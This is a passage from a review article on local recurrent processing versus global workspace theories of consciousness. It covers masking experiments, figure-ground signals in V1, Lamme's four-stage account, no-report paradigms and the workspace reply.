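# Local recurrent processing and local workspace theories of consciousness

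## What the dispute between local and global theories is about

The brain processes many sights, sounds and touches that a person never experiences. Theories of consciousness in neuroscience try to explain how the ones the person does experience differ, and they disagree about where in the brain the difference lies. Local theories place it in the region of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) that processes the thing perceived, such as face regions for a face or touch regions for a touch. Global theories hold that the person experiences the thing only once the information travels further, to systems for memory, planning and speech.

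If a face appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and another picture, the mask, follows soon enough, viewers do not see the face at all. In *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, Bruchmann, Gespers and colleagues started the mask 17 milliseconds after the face and had viewers rate on every trial whether they had experienced "nothing but the mask". With slightly more time or a slightly stronger image, a viewer will see the face on some trials and miss it on others. The screen shows the same thing each time, so something in the brain must differ between those trials.

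A stimulus can reach the cortex even when the person cannot report it. In monkeys, masking reduces a neuron's late activity but mostly spares its first response, according to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, and people can process the meaning of a masked word or number without being able to report it. The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes an experiment in which patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain looked for faces so degraded that they could only just detect them. Face-selective sites on the underside of visual cortex responded more strongly when the patient reported a face, and the size and timing of the response correlated with how accurately and how fast the patients answered. To a local theorist, the stronger response looks like a sign of the experience itself. A global theorist will want to know what happened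 in the frontal and parietal lobes, and will suspect that the stronger response only made information about the face more likely to reach them.

### Loops and specialised areas

Visual signals enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, then pass through a rough hierarchy of areas whose neurons respond to larger and more complex patterns. Feedforward connections carry signals up this hierarchy, and feedback connections carry signals back down. Horizontal connections link neurons within one area. A signal's first pass up the hierarchy, before any feedback, is called the feedforward sweep. Recurrent processing begins when neurons influence the neurons that drive them, through feedback or horizontal connections.

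Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, suggest why experience may depend on loops of this kind. A loop can amplify a weak signal, because each round of excitation feeds the next, and can hold the signal after the stimulus has gone. The two directions also seem to use different glutamate receptors, with the feedforward sweep relying mainly on fast AMPA receptors and feedback mainly on slower NMDA receptors. Local and global theories can both put recurrent processing at their centre, because a loop can sit inside a small patch of cortex or stretch from the back of the brain to the front. They disagree about how far the loop has to reach.

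An area is specialised for a domain when its neurons respond mostly to one kind of thing. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, mention maps of pitch in auditory cortex, maps of the body in the cortex for touch, and visual maps for features such as colour, motion and the identity of objects. Brain damage can show how narrow a specialisation is. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes LH, a Harvard student who could not recognise even his mother by her face after a car accident. LH could still see faces, and he matched photographs of the same person's face almost as well as anyone else, but he could not tell from a face who the person was. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the cortex has specialised areas, and for that reason, as Baars and colleagues remark, there are no exclusively global theories.

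### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* restates the puzzle he began with, which is that the brain does a great many things at once, most of them unconsciously, while the stream of consciousness is narrow and handles one thing at a time. Baars borrowed his answer from artificial intelligence, where collections of specialised programs had solved problems together through a shared memory. In passages collected in University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), he compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. Unconscious specialists compete or cooperate for access to it, with no central executive assigning the work. A specialist that gains access can broadcast its message to all the others that can interpret it.

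Baars and colleagues defend global broadcasting, which looks wasteful, by comparing it to a fire alarm. No one can know in advance which responders a new situation will need, so the signal goes to all of them and each interprets it in its own way. But this limits capacity, because incompatible broadcasts degrade each other and only one consistent content can dominate at a time. Baars and colleagues estimate that a conscious moment holds one to four unrelated items. They suggest that this small number may be a biological trade-off for global access, but admit that nobody has yet explained it satisfactorily.

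Baars first placed the workspace in a diffuse system running from the brainstem through the thalamus. By 2013 he and his colleagues held that a broadcast can start anywhere in the cortex and thalamus, and that visual experiences come mostly from visual cortex. The neural version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed with a colleague in 1998, places the workspace in excitatory neurons whose long fibres connect distant areas in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in prefrontal cortex, but Mashour and colleagues insist that the network is not located in any single area, and they also count parietal, anterior temporal and cingulate areas among its hubs.

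Computer simulations from 2003 and 2005 modeled the proposed mechanism with four levels of cortex and two representations at each level. A stimulus first sent a brief wave of activity up the levels. Slower feedback then allowed the advancing wave to amplify its own inputs. If the wave was strong enough, the whole network for that stimulus ignited, meaning that it jumped into a self-sustaining state. The workspace neurons that code the winning content inhibit the rest, which is how the theory explains the workspace's limited capacity. The winning content stays active long enough for other systems to use it. A wave below the threshold fades, and the stimulus remains subliminal.

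Van Vugt and colleagues (2018) looked for this pattern in monkeys, in an experiment that Mashour and colleagues describe at length. The monkeys reported a faint stimulus by moving their eyes to where it had been, while the researchers recorded from V1, the mid-level visual area V4, and prefrontal cortex. Seen and missed stimuli both activated V1 and V4, but only seen ones set off sudden, strong and lasting activity in prefrontal cortex. Signals from very weak stimuli tended to get lost between V1 and V4, while signals from stronger ones could reach V4 and still fail to ignite the frontal cortex. The frontal cortex also ignited on trials when the monkeys reported a stimulus that had not been shown.

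That is close to what the theory predicts. But late activity in V1 and V4 was also higher on seen trials, a small but statistically reliable difference of the kind local theorists look for.

On the local view, recurrent activity within one specialised part of the brain makes a content conscious by selecting, amplifying and holding it. The content may then be broadcast, which explains what the person can do with it, but the experience does not depend on the broadcast. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is the best-known version, and later authors have argued that ignition itself can be local.

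### Experience and access

The local view requires a distinction between experience and what a person can do with it, which Block supplied. He argued that people conflate two concepts under the word "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block thinks that no one can define it without circularity and that we can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He considers speech the least important of these uses because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

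Phenomenal and access consciousness usually occur together, so Block builds cases meant to separate them. He starts with blindsight, in which some patients with damage to V1 say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block counts the information about the line as access-unconscious, because the patient cannot use it until someone prompts a guess. He then imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself. The line's orientation comes to this patient's mind without any visual experience, which would be access without phenomenal consciousness.

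The opposite case, experience without access, matters more for a local theory. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's description, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, note that critics find it hard to tell experience without access from plain unconscious processing. In the drill example, you gave no sign before noon that would settle whether you were experiencing the noise.

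A global theorist needs only one concept of consciousness. Mashour and colleagues quote an earlier statement of the theory on which global availability is "what we subjectively experience as a conscious state", and throughout their review they use "conscious access" in place of "consciousness". On this view, if the viewer in the masking experiment sincerely denies having seen a face, and no information about the face is available to her, she did not see it. A local theorist has to distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access. If a loop within face cortex suffices for experience, then on some trials the loop may run while the broadcast fails. The viewer will say that she saw nothing, while the theory will imply that she had an experience of a face, which sounds like a contradiction unless the two are distinct.

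Accepting the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness does not settle the dispute. *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block, 1996) compares the two concepts to those of water and H2O, which are different concepts of one substance. Phenomenal and access consciousness may likewise be the same thing in the brain, so a global theorist can accept Block's concepts and deny that anything in nature separates them. Thirty years later, Mudrik and colleagues instead treat a suitable phenomenal format and access as two necessary conditions for any conscious experience, so processing that meets only one of them is unconscious. On this view, a local loop that could not influence the rest of the system would not be conscious, although they also doubt that the influence has to be as widespread as global workspace theory requires.

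### Comparing seen and unseen trials

Both camps mostly test their claims by searching for a neural correlate of consciousness, a programme that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. Aru et al. (2012) describe the aim as finding the minimal set of neural processes that are together sufficient for experiencing a particular content. "Minimal" matters because many conditions must be met before anyone sees anything, such as the brain being awake. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* treats these as background conditions and looks for what suffices once they are in place.

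Researchers typically use the contrastive method, which compares brain activity on trials where people perceive a stimulus with activity on trials where they do not. Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, argue for keeping the visual input identical across the two. Older masking experiments often made a face or word invisible by showing the mask sooner or for longer, so some of the difference in brain activity may have come from the mask. Many recent experiments instead use near-threshold stimuli, which a person sees on some trials and misses on others without any change to the display.

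Even when the stimuli are perfectly matched, a harder problem remains, because brain activity on seen and missed trials differs before and after the experience as well as during it. Aru et al. call these earlier and later differences prerequisites and consequences. In the monkeys that searched for faint stimuli, for example, the prerequisites included motivation and neuronal firing rates before the stimulus appeared, which helped to predict whether the monkeys would detect it. Activity that precedes a stimulus cannot be the experience of it, but it would still show up in a comparison of seen and missed trials.

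The consequences of conscious perception can just as easily be mistaken for its neural correlate. Cohen et al. (2024) point out that people who see a stimulus and have to report it are also likely to hold it in memory, categorise it and feel more confident in their judgement. The frontal ignition in the monkeys may partly reflect such consequences. The monkeys had to remember the stimulus's location only on trials where they saw it, since on missed trials they moved their eyes to a fixed default spot.

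Global and local theorists can accept the same recordings and still disagree about which activity is the correlate of consciousness. Global theorists think it is the frontal ignition, with the stronger response in face cortex as a prerequisite. Local theorists think it is the response in face cortex, with the frontal ignition as a consequence. More trials of the same kind would not settle which of them is right.

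### Taking away the report

Researchers use no-report experiments to try to break this tie. *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) argues that requiring reports had biased the search for the neural correlate of consciousness for decades by mixing the brain activity behind an experience with the activity behind reporting it. If a difference in activity between seen and unseen trials disappears when participants don't have to report, researchers usually attribute it to later processing. If the difference remains, it is still a candidate for the correlate.

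Without reports, experimenters need some other way to infer what a person perceives. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* distinguishes three:

- Participants work on a task in the centre of the screen and fail to notice other stimuli. The experimenter then tells them about these stimuli, and they notice them from then on, even while the stimuli remain irrelevant to the task.
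- Involuntary eye movements give the percept away while the participant merely watches.
- The experimenter shows stimuli above and below the threshold of perception and assumes that people see the stronger ones. This gives up the identical display, so the results need a report condition beside them in which the display stays constant.

Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, used eye movements instead of active reports to track what monkeys perceived during binocular rivalry. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and perception switches between the two while the input stays constant. A large proportion of the neurons they recorded in face-selective patches followed the perceived picture. This favours the local side, at least on the question of location. But Hesse and Tsao could also decode the suppressed picture from the same recordings on single trials.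 Information about a face can evidently be present in face cortex while the animal does not perceive that face, so a local theory has to specify which activity in the area counts as conscious.

The results for prefrontal cortex are mixed. Mudrik and colleagues report that removing the task usually reduces prefrontal activity considerably but leaves sensory activity largely unchanged, which counts against the claim that experience needs widespread activity. They add that most no-report studies still link some part of prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, to what people see. Mashour and colleagues note that prefrontal neurons coded the current percept in monkeys that passively watched rivalling pictures.

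These experiments have limits that affect the two sides unequally. A person who gives no report may still think about what she has just seen, so frontal activity that remains need not be part of the experience. The disappearance of a frontal signal is also weak evidence, because scalp electrodes can miss an effect that is brief or confined to a small group of neurons. A local theorist who relies on the missing signal is relying on this kind of null result. No-report designs also deal mainly with the consequences of experience. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* observes that researchers have done less to separate the correlate from its prerequisites. The global theorist's main suspicion about face cortex is that its stronger response is only a prerequisite for the experience.

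## 1995 to 2006: from feedback in visual cortex to recurrent processing theory

In the late 1990s Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels, neuroscientists at University College London, proposed that each specialised visual area produces a conscious experience of the attribute it processes, so visual consciousness has no single location in the brain. In their view, activity in the colour area V4 produces an experience of colour, and activity in the motion area V5 (also called MT) produces an experience of motion. Zeki and Bartels called these experiences micro-consciousnesses. Seeing a red ball fly past would consist of several of them together.

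Part of their evidence was that people perceive different attributes of the same object at different times. In *A direct demonstration of perceptual asynchrony in vision* (1997), Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki kept changing the colour and direction of motion of a pattern of squares, and asked viewers which colour went with which direction. In one version, which Zeki describes in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, a checkerboard switches between two colours and between moving up and moving down. Both switch at the same rate, but the experimenters vary the delay between them. Viewers paired the colours and directions wrongly in the way expected if they perceived colour before motion. In his review *Area V5*, Zeki puts the difference at about 80 milliseconds.

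Suppose that each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, and that the pattern turns red just as it switches from moving down to moving up. A viewer who perceives colour 80 milliseconds sooner than motion will see red with downward motion for the first 80 milliseconds, and red with upward motion for the other 170. If the upward motion instead starts 80 milliseconds before the red, she will perceive the two changes together and pair them easily. Moutoussis and Zeki concluded that the brain binds attributes that people perceive at the same time, even if they occurred at different times.

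*Quantized visual awareness* describes how Zeki and Bartels built on this. They cited evidence that people perceive colour, orientation and motion at different times, with lags of 30 to 40 milliseconds between one attribute and the next. They also cited patients with brain damage, some of whom lose colour vision (achromatopsia) while others lose the ability to see motion (akinetopsia). They reasoned that if experiences of colour and motion arrive separately and can be lost separately, separate systems must produce them.

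The lag is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, Lo and Zeki (2014) found that people also perceive two kinds of motion at different times, although the same visual areas process both. For example, viewers perceived motion that alternated between up and right sooner than motion that alternated between up and down. Lo and Zeki attribute this to differences in processing time, so a lag between two percepts need not mean that two areas each produced an experience. In *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*, Moutoussis later considered whether attention also plays a role. A global theorist can also explain the lag by saying that information about colour tends to reach the workspace before information about motion.

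Another objection is that the attributes depend on each other. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that people can experience a diffuse colour without any form, but never a form without some colour or brightness filling it in. If so, form cannot have a micro-consciousness of its own.

The proposal also didn't specify which activity in an area is enough for an experience. In 2002 Moutoussis and Zeki showed each eye the same picture with the colours reversed, so that the two images fused and the object in them became invisible. The invisible pictures activated the same areas as visible ones, including areas selective for faces, but more weakly. If any activity in a face area were enough for an experience, the viewers should have seen a face. *Behavior in Oblivion* reports that micro-consciousness later lost ground to theories built on feedback,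 which specify the kind of activity needed.

### A late signal in primary visual cortex

Victor Lamme, at the University of Amsterdam, later built his theory on a signal he found in V1. A V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the visual scene, its receptive field, and mostly to simple features such as the tilt of a line. For *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* (1995), Lamme recorded from V1 in awake macaques while they looked at a screen full of short slanted lines or moving dots. In one square patch, the lines slanted differently or the dots moved in a different direction, so the patch stood out from the background as a figure. The monkeys had learned to move their eyes to the figure.

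Almost every neuron responded more strongly to lines or dots in the figure than to those in the background. The figure was much larger than the receptive field, so the extra activity had to reflect what lay outside the receptive field. Lamme also varied the receptive field's position relative to the figure's border, and found the stronger response inside the figure but not outside it, even close to the edge. He concluded that the neurons were doing more than detecting edges, because the usual edge-detection mechanisms, such as inhibition between neighbouring neurons, would not produce such different responses on the two sides.

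The boost also comes late. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes three phases in the responses of the same V1 neurons. They respond to the orientation of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the display appears, to the boundary of the square at about 80 milliseconds, and to the square as a whole at about 120. When researchers removed higher visual areas, the neurons still responded to orientation and boundaries but no longer to the figure's surface. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel* therefore attributes the surface signal to feedback from V3 or above, and the boundary signal to feedback from V2 or to loops within V1.

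*Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme, 2001) compared V1 activity when monkeys saw a figure with activity when they missed it, as they sometimes do even when the figure is conspicuous. When the monkeys missed the figure, V1 activity later than 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed. The researchers placed this late activity between purely sensory processing and the stages that produce a decision or a movement.

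Masking has a similar effect. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002), Lamme and colleagues showed monkeys a second pattern less than 100 milliseconds after the figure. At the intervals that made the figure invisible, the figure-ground signal in V1 disappeared, while the first response to the lines stayed the same. At intermediate intervals the signal only weakened. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* notes that the monkeys' success at finding the figure tracked the strength of this signal more closely than it did the neurons' selectivity for orientation. *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007) reports a comparable result from scalp recordings in people. Visual areas beyond V1 still responded early on, even when viewers performed at chance.

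These experiments tie the late V1 signal to detection, but its source is disputed. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* explains masking without feedback. It treats the late response as an after-discharge, a burst of firing when the target disappears, which the mask suppresses through inhibition between neighbouring neurons in the feedforward pathway. If so, the target's duration should affect how well a mask works, and it does. The paper argues that Lamme's model predicts no such effect and is therefore false. It also cites experiments by Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider against the claim that V1 neurons separate figure from ground.

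But an after-discharge would not explain why the surface signal disappears when researchers remove higher areas. Newer recordings also make it harder to dismiss the figure-ground signal as an effect of the border. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* reports recordings from 111 sites in V1 and 75 in V4, in three monkeys that were judging contrast and could ignore which region was the figure. The study excluded V1 sites whose receptive fields overlapped an edge and kept the picture inside the receptive field the same for figures and backgrounds. The visual cortex still represented figures more strongly than backgrounds. So the signal is probably real and at least partly due to feedback, though masks could also work in other ways.

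### Magnetic pulses over V5 and V1

Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested the role of feedback in people with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends a magnetic pulse through the scalp to briefly excite or disrupt the cortex beneath. A pulse over V5 can make people see a phosphene, a flash of light, that appears to move. In their 2001 paper, *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*, they combined this pulse with one over V1 that was too weak to produce a phosphene by itself. When the V1 pulse followed the V5 pulse by roughly 5 to 45 milliseconds, it disrupted people's experience of the moving flash.

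Signals from an ordinary moving object pass through V1 before reaching V5, so a pulse over V1 might stop them from getting there. Here the activity began in V5, so a later pulse over V1 must have disrupted something that happened after V5 became active, most likely the return of the signal to V1. The short delay fits this explanation, since feedback between the two areas is fast.

Evidence from brain damage is mixed on whether V1 has to take part in visual awareness. The patient GY lost almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere and with it most of the right half of his visual field. *Awareness in primary visual cortex* recounts that when Cowey and Walsh (2000) stimulated the intact visual areas beyond V1 in his damaged hemisphere, he saw no phosphenes, although he did when they stimulated the other hemisphere. But Zeki and his collaborators had reported since 1993 that GY was sometimes conscious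 of fast motion in his blind field. If they are right, feedback to V1 is not necessary for every experience of motion.

A recurrent theory can be compatible with this, because V5 also exchanges signals with other areas, and those loops might be enough for a crude experience. But its proponents then have to drop the simple claim that visual experience always needs V1, and nobody can test the revised theory without knowing which other loops were active in GY.

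### From two modes of vision to four stages

*The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), by Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema, turned findings like these into a general account of vision. The account starts from how soon neurons in different areas respond to a new image. The first signals can reach V1 after about 35 milliseconds. According to Lamme's *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), each further level adds only about 10 milliseconds, so within 100 to 150 milliseconds the whole brain has received information about the image and begun to prepare possible movements.

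During this first sweep, neurons respond selectively to motion, depth, colour or shape, and some to faces, from their first spikes. They keep firing after the sweep has passed, while horizontal connections and feedback change what they respond to. A V1 neuron can therefore signal the tilt of a line at 40 milliseconds and the presence of a figure at 120. Recurrence starts in lower areas while the sweep is still reaching higher ones, so the sweep and recurrent processing overlap in time and differ in the route the signals take.

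Lamme and Roelfsema then suggested that the difference between the two modes might explain the difference between unconscious and conscious vision. They thought the feedforward sweep probably could not produce awareness, and that an object's features often need recurrent processing before people can become conscious of the object. Lamme's paper *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Awareness*, from the same year, likewise argues that recurrence is necessary, though neither claim implies that it is sufficient.

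To reach a local theory, Lamme had to separate awareness from attention. If people are aware only of what they attend to, then recurrent activity that represents an unattended object cannot be an experience. In *Why visual attention and awareness are different* (2003), he proposed that attention selects some inputs for deeper processing and report, while awareness depends on whether inputs undergo recurrent processing, which can also happen to inputs that attention does not select.

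In a 2010 paper, Lamme combined the two distinctions to define four stages. A signal may travel only through visual areas or reach the frontal and parietal areas that control attention and action, and in either case it may be feedforward or recurrent.

| Stage | Where activity occurs | Typical case | Can the person report it? | Conscious, according to Lamme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shallow feedforward | First pass through visual areas | Masked and unattended | No | No |
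| 2. Deep feedforward | First pass continues to frontal and motor areas | Masked but attended | No, though it may influence a response | No |
| 3. Local recurrence | Loops among visual areas | Unmasked but unattended | No | Yes |
| 4. Widespread recurrence | Loops include frontal and parietal areas | Unmasked and attended | Yes | Yes |

Both sides agree about stages one, two and four. Recurrent processing theorists count stage three as conscious, while workspace theorists call it "preconscious". Closer To Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* quotes Lamme's complaint that global workspace theory is "all about access but not about seeing".

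### Is recurrence enough?

Lamme makes his fullest argument that stage three is conscious in the 2006 paper. He starts from the claim that feedforward activity never produces an experience, however far it gets. Masked stimuli briefly activate neurons throughout the brain, including face-selective cells, the frontal eye fields (which help control eye movements) and motor cortex, yet people still deny seeing them. So an experience cannot consist simply of activity in the right place.

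This premise has good support, but a mask changes recurrence and also cuts short the firing of neurons in higher areas. The visibility of a masked face correlates strongly with how long face-selective cells stay active. Perhaps sustained firing in those cells would be enough for an experience even if no signal returned to V1. Lamme accepts that this is an open question and suggests blocking feedback to V1 with TMS while recording from face-selective cells, to test whether their activity alone could be enough.

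*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* raises a more radical objection, that vision does not need feedback to V1 at all. It proposes that feedforward activity in layer 4 of V1 already reflects what we see, while feedback reflects what we think about it. The paper argues that recurrent theorists confuse visibility with detectability. A monkey that fails to look at a figure has failed to detect it, but may still have seen the lines that make it up. The figure-ground experiments cannot rule this out, because the monkeys only had to show whether they had found the figure.

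Lamme then asks what makes stage four conscious, since everyone agrees that it is. Unlike masked processing, it has recurrent loops, and unlike stage three, it involves the frontal and parietal lobes. He argues that the essential feature must be recurrence rather than frontal and parietal involvement, because masked stimuli can activate neurons in those lobes without producing an experience.

But this does not follow, because masking shows only that frontal activity without recurrence isn't enough for experience, and stage four shows only that frontal activity with recurrence is. Neither result covers recurrence without frontal activity. Global theorists think that an experience needs both, in the form of long-range loops that include the frontal lobes, and the two results fit that view just as well.

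To test sufficiency directly, researchers need cases in which recurrence stays within visual cortex. Lamme describes two, one of which comes from the figure-detection experiments with monkeys. Supèr and colleagues used more catch trials, on which no figure appeared, and this made the monkeys more reluctant to report one. The recurrent signal in V1 was then present even when a monkey failed to report a figure that was there.

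The other case is an experiment by Scholte and colleagues (2006) on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. People watched a stream of black and white letters in the centre of a screen and reported the white vowels. Now and then, square figures appeared in the texture around the letters. Afterwards, half of the participants said they had not seen any squares. Electrical, magnetic and blood-flow recordings showed that the squares had evoked recurrent interactions between several visual areas even in these participants. The signals spread more widely, possibly into the frontal and parietal lobes, only in people who reported the squares.

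Something similar can happen in hearing, although the evidence there doesn't isolate recurrence. *Neuronal figure-ground responses in primate primary auditory cortex* describes monkeys listening for a set of tones that changed together against a background of other tones. When they missed this figure, neurons in auditory cortex still fired more than on trials without one. The difference was small, with a median score of about 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 means firing doesn't distinguish the two kinds of trial. The response was larger when the monkeys detected the figure.

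If the responses of the monkeys and the participants accurately reflect what they saw, these results refute Lamme's theory, because they show recurrence without experience. Lamme replies that we should not assume this. He argues that more catch trials changed the monkeys' willingness to respond, and that there is no reason to think the extra trials changed what the monkeys saw. The people in the letter task answered afterwards, so they may have seen the squares and forgotten them.

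Lamme adds that researchers already choose which behaviour to count as evidence of consciousness. In blindsight, they treat patients' ability to point to an object as unconscious. In neglect, where damage to one side of the brain makes patients ignore the opposite side of space, they take a failure to look at or handle an object as a sign that the patient is not conscious of it. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, say that they do not see an object on the left but can draw it with the left hand. The speaking hemisphere cannot report what the other hemisphere processes, but Lamme doubts that this makes the other hemisphere unconscious.

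This reply shows that a missing report does not prove a missing experience, but it does not show that there was an experience. To settle that, Lamme proposes trusting reports in the clear cases and using brain activity to decide the rest. He sees no reason to doubt people who report a clearly visible object or deny seeing a deeply masked one. Recurrence is present in the first case and absent in the second, so he thinks we can argue that a person was conscious when recurrence occurs without a report.

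The clear cases cannot show that local recurrence is the right measure, because clear seeing involves both local and widespread recurrence, and deep masking involves neither. A measure of widespread recurrence would sort these cases just as well, but it would classify the unnoticed squares the opposite way. Preferring the local measure requires some further reason to think that local recurrence matters.

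Lamme takes one reason from integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information. On that theory, consciousness requires strong mutual interactions between neurons, which can occur anywhere in the cortex, and several integrated groups can exist at once. One group might represent the letters while another represents the squares, and both would be conscious. But this reason relies on a theory that workspace theorists reject. It also leaves unclear whose experience the second group would be, a problem that comes up again in later debates over whether local experiences add up to one mind.

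Lamme suggests that we could define consciousness as recurrent processing. He compares this to classifying dolphins as mammals or sodium as a metal, where scientists overrode appearances because the new classification explained more. The comparison is fair, but such a definition has to be justified by what it explains, and Lamme himself says that his may not be the right one. If local recurrence turned out to explain grouping and learning but little about why people see what they see, scientists could keep the category and stop calling it "consciousness".

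### What recurrence might do

Lamme thinks recurrence explains a good deal, starting with how we organise what we see. In *The Crack of Dawn*, he reviews which visual functions need consciousness and finds that surprisingly many run without it, including some grouping. If a higher-level neuron receives input from a fixed combination of lower-level ones, it can respond to that combination on the first pass, and this selectivity persists under masking and anaesthesia. A face-selective neuron can work this way.

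The brain can't have a dedicated neuron for every arrangement of objects it might meet. To see a square made of slanted lines, it has to relate the responses of many V1 neurons that each cover only a small part of the square. Feedback could do this. A neuron in a higher area has a larger receptive field, so it can respond to the whole square and send signals back to the V1 neurons that cover it. Their activity then marks the lines as parts of one thing. Lamme connects this to experience because we see surfaces and objects against a background, while the first response in V1 contains only scattered features.

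However, *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* presents evidence that separating figure from ground may not need feedback. Neurons in V1 respond less when similar lines surround their receptive field, and this suppression can arrive too early for feedback to have caused it. Inactivating V2, the main source of feedback to V1, left such effects intact. The finding hardest to reconcile with Lamme's account is that animals without several higher areas could still detect textured figures, although their perception of figure and ground was impaired. The paper concludes that the brain can segment a scene automatically and without awareness.

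Early suppression could explain how V1 neurons detect the boundary, which might be enough for an animal to notice that something is there. But it doesn't explain the later boost across the whole surface, which disappeared without the higher areas. The link between recurrence and surfaces therefore holds up better than the general claim that all grouping of new arrangements depends on recurrence.

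The other function is learning. According to the Hebb rule, the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active at the same time. In a feedforward sweep, activity has largely moved on by the time the next area responds, but in a loop the sending and receiving neurons fire together. Recurrence should therefore change these connections. Lamme claims that stimuli which evoke only feedforward activity have no lasting effect, and he concludes that "we need consciousness to learn".

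He cites an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues (2001), whose title describes it as perceptual learning without perception. If people can learn from something they cannot report, and learning needs recurrence, then recurrence must have occurred without a report. But it doesn't follow that they experienced it. A critic could conclude from the same data that recurrence and learning both happen unconsciously. Similarly, even if synapses can change without the frontal lobes, the frontal lobes may still be necessary for experience.

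Lamme offers a test that could help. The colour we see on a surface depends on the light from everything around it, so it can stay the same while the wavelength reaching the eye changes. Lamme predicts that if unreported recurrence carries experience, learning should follow the colour people would see rather than the wavelength, even when they cannot report what they have learned. A positive result would show that unreported processing had reached the level at which the brain computes colour, but a workspace theorist could still say that the brain does this unconsciously.

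### Four markers to look for

If recurrence within sensory cortex is enough for an experience, four things should be true of the activity that makes the difference.

If a local theory is right, conscious and unconscious processing should differ in the cortex that handles the content. Activity should differ between seen and unseen motion in V5 and the areas that exchange signals with it, and the same should hold for faces in face-selective cortex, sounds in auditory cortex and touch in somatosensory cortex. Lamme's evidence came almost entirely from vision, so the claims about other senses are predictions. Failing to find such a difference with good recordings would be strong evidence against a local theory. Finding one would be weaker evidence for it, because under global workspace theory the winning content should also be amplified in sensory cortex.

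The activity should begin soon after the feedforward sweep passes through that cortex. In V1, the sweep arrives at about 40 milliseconds and the figure-ground signal follows at around 100 to 120, so a visual marker should appear at about that time or a little later, depending on the area and the strength of the stimulus. That is well before the P3b, a positive scalp voltage that begins at about 300 milliseconds and that researchers long took as a sign of global broadcast. An early marker could still be only a prerequisite for the experience, but if the earliest reliable difference between seen and unseen stimuli were as late as the P3b, local recurrence could hardly be what made people see.

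The difference should also remain when people do not have to report what they perceive. If someone clearly sees a face and nobody asks her about it, both sides agree that she has the experience, and the local marker should remain while activity tied to the task disappears. If she denies having seen the face, as people did with Scholte's squares, a local theory still allows the marker to appear, but a critic will call that activity unconscious. A missing marker would therefore count against a local theory in the first case but not in the second.

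Finally, blocking feedback should abolish both the marker and the experience while leaving the feedforward sweep intact. Masking and the V5 experiment approximate this, as do later studies that disrupt early visual cortex at specific times. *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure-ground segregation*, for example, used an early window of 96 to 119 milliseconds. If people still saw normally with every relevant loop blocked, recurrence would not be necessary for experience. But even a complete loss of experience would show only that recurrence is necessary. To show that local recurrence is sufficient, an experimenter would have to keep the loops in sensory cortex running, prevent their signals from reaching the rest of the brain, and find out whether the person still had the experience without relying on what she says or does.

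## 2003 to 2011: the workspace reply and the dispute over unreported experience

Workspace theorists accept that loops can run in visual cortex while a person reports nothing. In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) called this state "preconscious" and gave it a place in their own theory. They argued that people miss a stimulus either because it is too weak or because it is strong enough but arrives while their attention is elsewhere. Researchers had often failed to distinguish these two cases, and Dehaene and colleagues thought this was why brain-imaging experiments on consciousness seemed to contradict each other.

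### Too weak, or strong but unattended

In their taxonomy, a stimulus that is too weak to ignite the workspace receives only subliminal processing, even if the person is attending to it. A heavily masked word, for example, sends a pulse of activity through the brain that weakens from one area to the next and dies out within a second or two. Attention can strengthen this pulse without making the stimulus conscious. The blindsight patient GY, for instance, responded faster and more accurately to a target in his blind field when a visible arrow had pointed to it, but still said he could not see the target.

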